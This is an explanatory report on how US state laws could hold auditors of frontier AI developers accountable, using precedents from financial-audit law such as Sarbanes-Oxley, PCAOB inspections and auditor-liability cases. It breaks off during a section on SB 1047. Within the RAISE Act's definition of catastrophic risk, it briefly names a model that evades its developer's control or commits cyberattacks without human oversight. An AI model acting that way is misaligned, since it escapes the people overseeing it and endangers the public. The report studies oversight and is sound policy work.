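# Auditors of Frontier AI Developers under State Law: Duties, Independence and Penalties for Misconduct

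## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is, and who can be held responsible

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside body checks whether the company meets stated requirements for managing the dangers of its most powerful models. The audit ends in a signed report. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models that can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. US state laws identify these companies by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test is meant to single out well-resourced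 companies, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Outside review of frontier AI developers began as a private arrangement in which the developer decided whom to let in. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In September California created a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A state that relies on auditors has to decide what happens when an audit proves worthless.

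### Developer, auditor and public

Accountants think of this kind of work as a relationship among three parties. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), identifies them as the responsible party, whose operations or information are examined; the practitioner, who examines them; and the users, who rely on the result. In an AI audit, the responsible party is the developer (the auditee), the practitioner is the auditor, and the users are the state and the public. The public includes customers, insurers and people whom a failure could harm even if they never used the product.

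Unlike a bank that orders a report on its supplier's controls, a developer that posts an audit on its website does not know who will read it, and neither does the auditor. ICAEW advises practitioners to accept such work only where they can identify a typical user, such as an investor, because otherwise they may be unable to judge which criteria are suitable. The public is a very wide class of user by that standard. ICAEW also wants the engagement letter and the report to make clear to whom the auditor owes a duty of care.

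Either side may hire the auditor, and ICAEW expects proof of independence in both cases. In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses the auditor and pays any fee. The basic conflict is that the company being examined helps decide who examines it and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, describes how this puts pressure on auditors even when nobody makes a threat. Developers take part voluntarily and set much of the contract. An assessor that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and so to soften a finding about the current one.

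Many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluation groups, have roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff respectively. An organisation of that size could depend on one large client to survive the year.

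Laws on auditors treat ordinary fees, financial interests and contingent fees differently. An ordinary fee is payment for the work. A financial interest is a stake in the developer, such as shares, and a contingent fee depends on what the audit finds, such as a bonus for a clean report. A legislature can ban shareholdings and contingent fees but still allow ordinary fees, which leave the auditor wanting to be rehired the next year. Other ties have little to do with money. ICAEW warns of the "self-review threat", which arises when an auditor checks work it helped to prepare, and of over-familiarity when the same senior people stay on one client for a long time.

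Someone other than the developer could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, pools of money controlled by a regulator, and a levy on the industry, and they think insurers and regulators have better reasons than the auditee to want an accurate result. They recommend none of these options because there is little evidence on how they work in practice. The argument for leaving things as they are is largely that auditors want to protect their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the example also weakens the argument, since the fear of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

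### Auditing a company, testing a model, inspecting for the state

The vocabulary in this field is loose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Brundage and colleagues define the terms more strictly: verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and an audit systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. They propose a scale of levels to express how much assurance an audit gives, which depends on the auditor's access and methods.

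For the state laws, the important distinction is between an audit, which checks the company's compliance, and an evaluation in the narrow sense, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask a model a series of questions about growing a dangerous virus and measure how much the answers would help a novice. An auditor checks whether the company had promised to run that test before release, whether it did, who saw the score, and whether the decision to release followed the company's published rule. A developer that skips every promised test should fail its audit even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a developer's rules are so weak that a dangerous model gets through, the auditor will have no violation to report as long as the developer followed them.

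Most outside work so far has been evaluation rather than auditing, partly because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers have seldom made claims specific enough for anyone to confirm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessors who supply expertise or staff that a company's own testing team lacks, rather than checking the developer's conclusions. An assessor in that role is closer to a contractor, and would face the self-review problem if it later audited the same tests. An audit is also limited by the quality of the evaluations it covers, since an auditor can confirm that a test took place on schedule even if the test was poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

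In a government inspection, the state examines a company with its own staff and under its own legal powers, and the company is not its client. Government testing of AI models has mostly been voluntary for developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release on this basis and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise and speed. This concern is weaker in Britain, where the institute reports over 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research combined. The American centre has far fewer resources.

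### What there is to audit

Under the state laws, an auditor measures a developer mainly against its frontier AI framework, the document in which the developer publishes its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Frameworks rely heavily on thresholds: the developer names a level of ability that would make a model dangerous,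 describes how it will test for that level, and sets out the safeguards it will apply if the model reaches it.

California's law, SB 53, came first. Also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or TFAIA, it became law on September 29, 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, review it at least once a year, and give reasons for any material change within 30 days (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responses to safety incidents, and the dangers of models that the company uses only internally. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments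 and states how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan but is stricter in a few details. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 and signed the amended, final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must also report critical safety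 incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement that names their main owners, and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

Neither law makes an outside audit compulsory. Both require the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and a developer that uses them sparingly can describe that. (Earlier versions of both bills contained audit clauses, which the legislatures dropped.)

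People disagree about how much checking SB 53 still provides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a system in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports ARI on this point, because the material a developer must send or publish is its own account, in summary and with redactions where it can justify them. *Trust but Verify* also concedes that California needs a stronger assessment ecosystem. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*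 (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is still the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

An outside audit would fill only part of the gap. The developer writes the framework, so an auditor who checks compliance with it learns whether the company kept its promises, but learns much less about whether they were good. Both states also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague.

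### One unopened log, three states of mind

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's log of safety tests shows that nobody ran this test on the latest model. An outside auditor, who never opened the log, signs a report stating that the developer carried out every test it had promised. The report is false regardless of the auditor's state of mind, but how the law treats the auditor may depend on it.

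If the auditor took a manager's word and had no sign of trouble, the fault is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a competent auditor would take. Delaware's criminal code, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Definitions relating to state of mind*, defines negligence more generally as a failure to exercise the standard of care of a reasonable person. Negligence doesn't require proof that the auditor suspected anything. But a court does need some idea of what competent auditors do, which is hard to establish because assessors still use different threat models, scoring rules and procedures. A competent auditor would clearly have opened the test log, but it is currently unclear whether one would also have rerun the test.

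An auditor acts with reckless disregard by going ahead despite a known or obvious risk that a statement is false or that someone is breaching a duty. An example is an auditor who signs after an engineer tells them that the team cut its safety testing short to make the release date. Reckless disregard is more culpable than negligence but less culpable than knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law, describes a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and requires that doing so be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Cases in which the auditor claims not to have noticed an obvious risk are harder, and courts have developed their own tests for them.

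Under New York's penal law, as published by FindLaw, a person acts knowingly when aware that the circumstance in question exists. An auditor who signs off after reading an email in which the head of testing admits that the test never took place has that knowledge. Even without opening the log, the auditor doesn't have to infer a risk that the test was skipped, because the email states it.

Some statutes define "knowingly" more broadly. The False Claims Act, a federal law against false claims for government money, defines it to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* explains. Deliberate ignorance would cover an auditor who suspects what the log contains and avoids opening it so as not to find out. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu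 Inc* (2023), a dispute over the prices that pharmacies reported to public health programmes, the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, even if the rule was ambiguous on its face. Frameworks contain many ambiguous phrases, so a state law in the same terms might well apply to an auditor who privately thought that the developer had broken a vague commitment but certified the opposite. The False Claims Act is a civil law, as the state AI laws mostly are, which makes it a closer comparison than the penal codes, whose definitions were written for crimes and are only a guide.

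The standard of fault determines which of these auditors escapes liability. If the law punishes only knowing misconduct, the first two escape. If it also punishes recklessness, only the trusting auditor escapes, which gives auditors an incentive to ask few questions so that they hear few warnings. A negligence standard removes that incentive but exposes small organisations to claims over honest mistakes in a field that has barely agreed on its methods. Brundage and colleagues seek a middle way, with legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice, though this protection will be worth more once such practice exists.

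### Where the penalty falls

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fine the developer. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine at $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue for it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the version the governor first signed. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. In the case of the unopened log, either state could fine the developer for skipping the test, but neither law penalizes the auditor who covered for it.

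A fine on the auditor punishes the person who signed the audit. It is also a far heavier penalty than the same fine on a large developer, which would hardly notice a sum that could close a group of twenty people. Some laws instead take away the auditor's official status. California's AB 1405 forbids anyone outside the state register to offer or conduct an AI audit, so an auditor removed from the register can no longer do that work in California. Losing a designation can be milder if it is a mark of official approval and the auditor may keep working without it, though the auditor will lose clients who wanted the mark.

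The remaining sanction is a private lawsuit for compensation by someone who suffered harm or relied on the report. The New York and Illinois laws both expressly state that they create no such right. WSGR Data Advisor observes that California's law has no comparable disclaimer, but the law leaves civil penalties to the Attorney General and lets employees sue only over retaliation for whistleblowing. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under other law, so an ordinary negligence claim remains possible in principle. It is doubtful that a stranger who read the report on a website could win such a claim against the auditor, and this uncertainty is why ICAEW is so particular about engagement letters.

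### Five questions for every law

The statutes and bills on AI auditors differ a good deal in their wording, but the differences that matter come down to five questions.

1. Duties: what must the auditor examine, with what access, and what must the report contain?
2. Independence: which ties to the developer does the law forbid, and who chooses and pays the auditor?
3. State of mind: does a careless audit break the law, or only a reckless or knowingly false one?
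4. Sanction: does the penalty fall on the developer or the auditor, and does it cost money, standing or the right to work?
5. Control of quality: who checks the auditors? Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without a body of that kind, the unopened log is likely to come to light only if an insider talks or something goes badly wrong.

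## How the law treats auditors of company accounts

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen around the time the energy company Enron failed, and Andersen passed. Andersen had audited Enron since the 1980s. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Enron's finance chief was using partnerships he controlled to keep debt off the company's balance sheet and to record profits it had not made. Andersen approved the accounts. Enron corrected them in November 2001, which wiped out nearly $600 million of past profit, and filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

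Andersen's Houston staff shredded Enron papers as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then little remained of the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people. The criminal case concerned the shredding, not the quality of the audits.

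Nobody can prove that the consulting fees corrupted Andersen's judgment. The pressure on an auditor is easier to see in *BIM Intermobiliare SGR v. Grant Thornton LLP* (2012), a federal appeals decision from the Second Circuit about Grant Thornton's audit of the broadband company Winstar. In 1999 Grant Thornton earned $275,000 for auditing Winstar and over $2 million for consulting. That year Winstar warned that it would probably leave if Grant Thornton's tax and other accounting work disappointed, and at least one Winstar director wanted the audit partner removed. Grant Thornton assigned a new partner and a new manager to the audit, neither of whom had audited a telecommunications company.

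Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, shortly after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted hiding billions of dollars in costs. The act set new limits on auditors' ties to their clients and gave the profession an outside regulator.

### Independence after Enron

The Act bars a firm from selling certain other services to a public company it audits. The list covers bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management and personnel functions, investment banking and broking, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. Most would create the self-review threat that ICAEW warns of. The firm may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance.

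The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave a client's audit after five years, and rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, then keep them off it for another five. The firm itself can keep the same client for decades. The law also sets a waiting period to deal with auditors who hope for a job with the client. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the year before the current audit began. The risk of losing the client gives the firm a reason to watch where its staff go.

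SEC rules have banned contingent fees since 2000, and the PCAOB later adopted its own ban. SEC rules also bar people who work on an audit from owning any shares in the client. The company may still pay the auditor an ordinary fee, but its audit committee now hires the auditor and sets the fee, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited. Congress did not try having an outsider assign the auditor, which researchers have since tested in a field experiment in India.

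### How the PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines firms

The SEC appoints the five board members of the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee, which will raise $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. A firm must register with the board before it may audit a US public company. However, caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports, citing the board's annual report, that 863 of 1,444 registered firms performed no audits of public companies or broker-dealers and played no substantial part in one.

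Most of the board's staff work on inspections. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. They choose individual audits, mostly those that look risky and some at random, and review the auditor's files. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still be correct. An inspector like this would discover the unopened safety log by reading the auditor's file.

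The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private for 12 months and releases them only if the firm has not dealt with them to the board's satisfaction. In September 2026, it published two reports expanded to include such criticisms (PCAOB, 2026).

The latest results for the six largest firms came out on August 13, 2026 and cover inspections carried out in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

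| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined deficiency rate for the "Big Four" firms fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Because inspectors seek out risky audits, none of these figures is an estimate for all audits. They do show that firms with detailed standards, long experience and an annual inspection still sign some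 reports without adequate evidence.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains EY's fall at 1 in 6,000. The earlier trend pointed to a Big Four rate of 14 to 17 percent. He also notes that the board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. A firm has 30 days to privately contest a draft report with the board, and can then privately ask the SEC to review the final findings. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings at a firm's request, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. His statistics cannot show whether EY's audits improved or the inspections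 became more lenient.

The sanctions the board can impose depend on the auditor's state of mind. For a single negligent breach, Sarbanes-Oxley allows the board to censure the auditor, require training or impose a fine, originally capped at $2 million for a firm and $100,000 for an individual. The board can suspend or revoke a firm's registration, or bar an individual, only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct or for repeated negligence. Fines for such conduct were originally capped at $15 million for a firm and $750,000 for an individual. Inflation adjustments have since raised all of these caps.

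The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. His chief of staff also used to work at EY, and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals against inspection findings, is a former EY partner. Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of EY's case.

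The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and it expects its staff to shrink from 864 to 817, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. These cuts are modest, and changes to inspections may matter more. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported in June that Logothetis planned to revamp the inspection programme. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. However, Logothetis wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027, and in November the board created five specialised enforcement units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The board will probably continue,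 but as a gentler regulator than the one usually assumed in AI policy proposals.

### Recklessness in securities fraud

Investors who sue an auditor for fraud usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had sold customers shares in accounts that did not exist, and hid the scheme by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers lost because they alleged only negligence, arguing that a careful auditor would have discovered the mail rule and questioned it.

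The Supreme Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and the federal appeals courts have accepted that it can be. Their usual definition is conduct that is "highly unreasonable, representing an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", where the danger was known to the defendant or too obvious to miss. For auditors, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also requires that the conduct "approximate an actual intent to aid in the fraud" (*In re Advanced Battery Technologies*, 2015). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires either an audit so poor that it "amounted to no audit at all" or "an egregious refusal to see the obvious", a test it used in 2016 when it dismissed a claim against Deloitte. A longer version of this test, in *Komie v. Deloitte & Touche LLP*, also covers a refusal "to investigate the doubtful" and judgments that no reasonable accountant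 would have made.

Courts differ over how close recklessness must come to intent. In *Reiger v. Price Waterhouse Coopers LLP* (2000), the Southern District of California quoted a Ninth Circuit ruling that recklessness counts only where it reflects "some degree of intentional or knowing misconduct". But in 2011 the Ninth Circuit refused to give auditors extra protection when investors plead the auditors' state of mind, according to Gordon Rees' *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Increases Vulnerability of Auditors in Suits*.

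The Second Circuit applied this test to the auditors of Advanced Battery Technologies, a Chinese battery maker listed in the United States. For 2007, the company reported revenue of $31.9 million and a profit of $10.2 million to the SEC, but revenue of about $145,000 and a loss of $1 million to the Chinese authorities. Its auditors never compared the two sets of filings. An accounting expert for the investors who sued said that any reasonable auditor would have obtained the Chinese filings. The court still threw out the claim against the auditors, partly because no accounting standard specifically required them to look at foreign filings. The judges also thought it somewhat more likely that the company had given its auditors false data.

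The Winstar case had the opposite outcome. Winstar had propped up its 1999 revenue with large deals at the end of each quarter, which accounted for about 26 percent of its reported operating revenue. In one of them it recorded $15 million from selling equipment to a distributor that normally bought direct from the manufacturer. Grant Thornton's file held no agreement from the buyer, and no employee who was asked could remember the sale. Grant Thornton regarded the large deals as red flags and asked customers for documents, but it approved the accounts without hearing from four of them. A trial judge dismissed the case, impressed by the firm's 1,928 hours of work and 3,000 pages of working papers. The Second Circuit revived it and held that the hours "cannot, standing alone, immunize an accountant". It held that the investors had enough evidence for a jury to find that the firm had seen the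 fraud and gone along with it, but did not decide whether the firm had done so.

Grant Thornton was at greater risk of liability because its staff had asked good questions and then signed off without getting answers, while auditors who never thought to check the Chinese filings escaped liability.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It applies to the documents a company files when it offers shares to the public, and an accountant who certified misleading figures in them must prove that it took reasonable care. But in *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim over PwC's opinion on Bloom Energy's accounts. It held that an audit opinion neither makes the auditor strictly liable for errors in the client's accounts nor guarantees that there are none. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026, according to King & Spalding's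 *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability* (2026).

### Improper professional conduct under Rule 102(e)

The SEC can also act against an accountant without proving fraud. Rule 102(e) of its Rules of Practice lets it censure, suspend or bar professionals who practise before it, and a barred accountant can no longer audit public companies. For years the rule punished "improper professional conduct" without defining it. In 1998 a federal appeals court threw out a case against two accountants and said the SEC's position came close to a "license to charge and prove improper professional conduct whenever it pleases".

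The SEC responded with the *Amendment to Rule 102(e) of the Commission's Rules of Practice* (1998), which defines three kinds of misconduct. Each requires a violation of "applicable professional standards":

- "Intentional or knowing conduct, including reckless conduct".
- "A single instance of highly unreasonable conduct" when the accountant "knows, or should know, that heightened scrutiny is warranted".
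- "Repeated instances of unreasonable conduct" that "indicate a lack of competence to practice before the Commission".

The SEC deliberately placed the second between negligence and recklessness. It had first proposed to punish a single "unreasonable" act in such circumstances. Many accountants objected that this would penalise honest errors of judgment and make auditors timid, and three of the five largest firms suggested "highly unreasonable" instead. Others replied that investors need protection from ordinary negligence too. The SEC adopted the firms' wording, partly because it had other powers against negligent auditors. The test is how far the accountant departed from professional standards, regardless of intent.

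Recklessness has the same basic definition here as in fraud cases, but it is easier to prove. The D.C. Circuit's *Marrie, Michael J., et al v. SEC* (2004) concerned two auditors of a chip maker that had invented sales. When the company corrected its accounts, a $5 million profit became a $15.2 million loss. An SEC judge cleared the auditors because they had not come close to intending to help the fraud. The Commission overruled the judge and barred both auditors, reasoning that the test was whether they had recklessly broken auditing standards. The court agreed that this is the test under the 1998 rule, but it set the bar aside because the audit dated from 1994, when the rule was still unclear. Congress wrote the 1998 rule's definition into Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002. Under the present rule, an auditor who skips required work can lose the right to practise even if the client's figures are right.

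### Outsiders who relied on a careless audit

A client can sue its auditor for breach of contract or negligence. State courts have been wary of claims by anyone else since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Touche, Niven & Co. had audited a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies of its balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet included about $700,000 of invented debts owed to the importer. Ultramares, a lender whose name the auditors did not know, relied on it and lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because gross carelessness can be evidence that an auditor did not genuinely believe its own certificate.

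New York refined the rule in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985). An outsider can now sue an auditor for negligence if the auditor knew that its report would serve a particular purpose, knew that the outsider would rely on it, and acted towards the outsider in a way that showed it understood that reliance.

California took a somewhat more generous position in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had put money into Osborne Computer shortly before it collapsed, and a jury awarded them about $4.3 million for the auditor's negligence. The state's supreme court reversed the award. It held that only the client can sue for negligence as such, but that outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor knew its report was meant to influence them in a transaction it knew about. The judges worried that auditors would face liability out of proportion to their fault, since managers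 write the accounts and auditors only check them. They added that sophisticated investors can protect themselves, for instance by commissioning their own audit. That argument is much weaker for small investors, and it would be weaker still for members of the public reading a safety audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 450/30.1*, part of the Public Accounting Act, protects licensed accountants from lawsuits by people other than their clients unless the accountants commit fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or knew that "a primary intent of the client" was to benefit or influence the particular person who is suing. An accountant can narrow the second exception by telling the client in writing who is meant to rely on the work and sending those people a copy. After that, only those people and the client can sue for negligence. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Freeman, Freeman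 & Salzman, P.C. v. Lipper* confirms that where no such document exists, outsiders can still sue if they show what the client intended and that the accountant knew it. In a 2019 case, several companies blamed accountants for missing an employee's embezzlement, but the audit contract met the requirement for written notice and defeated the claim, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Atlas v. Mayer Hoffman McCann, P.C* (2019).

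### One empty warehouse in three states

Suppose that a furniture maker's accounts list $5 million of stock in a warehouse that is actually empty. The auditor never visits the warehouse and certifies the accounts. An investor reads them, puts in $2 million and loses it all when the company fails. Whether the investor can sue the auditor under state law depends on where the case is heard and on what the auditor knew:

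| What the auditor did and knew | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless; had never heard of the investor | No | No | No |
| Careless; the client had said that the audit was for this investor, but the auditor had no contact with them | Probably not | Yes, for negligent misrepresentation | Yes, unless a written notice names only other people |
| Careless; sent the report to the investor and discussed the investment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same exception |
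| Knew that the warehouse was empty | Yes, for fraud | Yes, for fraud | Yes, for fraud |

Now suppose that the warehouse's landlord had told the auditor in writing that the furniture maker moved out a year ago, and the auditor filed the letter and signed the audit report anyway. That looks like an egregious refusal to see the obvious. The investor could bring a federal fraud claim in any of the three states, even if the auditor had never heard of the investor. In New York, *Ultramares* would support a state fraud claim as well. Without the letter, the unknown investor has no case under section 10(b) either, and so cannot recover the loss from the auditor.

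### What carries over to AI audits

The independence rules carry over most easily to AI auditors. A regulator doesn't need to know what a good AI audit looks like to check whether an auditor owns shares in a developer, earns a bonus for a clean report or has just hired out its staff to write the developer's safety tests. The practical difficulty is that a long waiting period or a strict ban on other work, which has little effect on a large accounting firm, could take away much of the staff or income of a twenty-person evaluation group.

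A state can also copy registration, inspection and graded penalties. But except in plain cases such as the unopened log, finding that an auditor lacked "sufficient appropriate" evidence requires agreement on how much evidence is enough. AI auditors have only competing proposals on that subject, whereas accountants have thousands of pages of standards.

The lack of professional standards for AI auditors also affects liability. An auditor who signs without opening the log has done close to no audit under any standards. One who reads the log but does not rerun a suspicious test is more like the auditors of Advanced Battery, who escaped liability partly because no standard required the extra step. Rule 102(e) goes further and makes a breach of professional standards part of the offence, so if a state borrowed its wording today, an AI auditor would have few standards to breach. A legislature can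 fill some of the gap by listing the necessary steps in the statute. It can also rely on an existing profession, and California's AB 1405 has a route for licensed accountants, but accounting standards were not written for judging whether a test for biological weapons risk is sound.

Of these rules, the limits on claims by outsiders apply least well to AI auditors. Illinois protects only people licensed or authorised under its accounting law, so an AI evaluation group without that status would not be covered, and the protection expires on January 1, 2029 unless the legislature renews it. More importantly, Cardozo and his successors were ruling on financial losses, and courts have long been more willing to let strangers sue over physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*,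 which had given the shoes its seal of approval. If a careless auditor passed a developer whose dangerous model then injured people, the victims' lawyers would be more likely to cite *Hanberry* than *Bily*. The victims would still have to prove that the audit was careless and that a better one would have prevented the harm.

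## Audit clauses that failed or were removed, 2024 and 2025

Before Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, five other bills had at some stage included a clause requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors. California's governor vetoed one of them. Legislators in California and New York cut the audit clause from two more before passing them. The other two, in Illinois and Michigan, kept the clause but had not passed.

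### SB 1047 and its penalty for auditors

The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The bill required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework, and to be able to shut their models down. It also required them to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

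The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report assessing in detail what the developer had done to comply, identifying any violations, and recommending improvements. The report would also have had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. Auditors would have seen unredacted material, and the developer would have published the report with redactions for trade secrets, public safety and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report.

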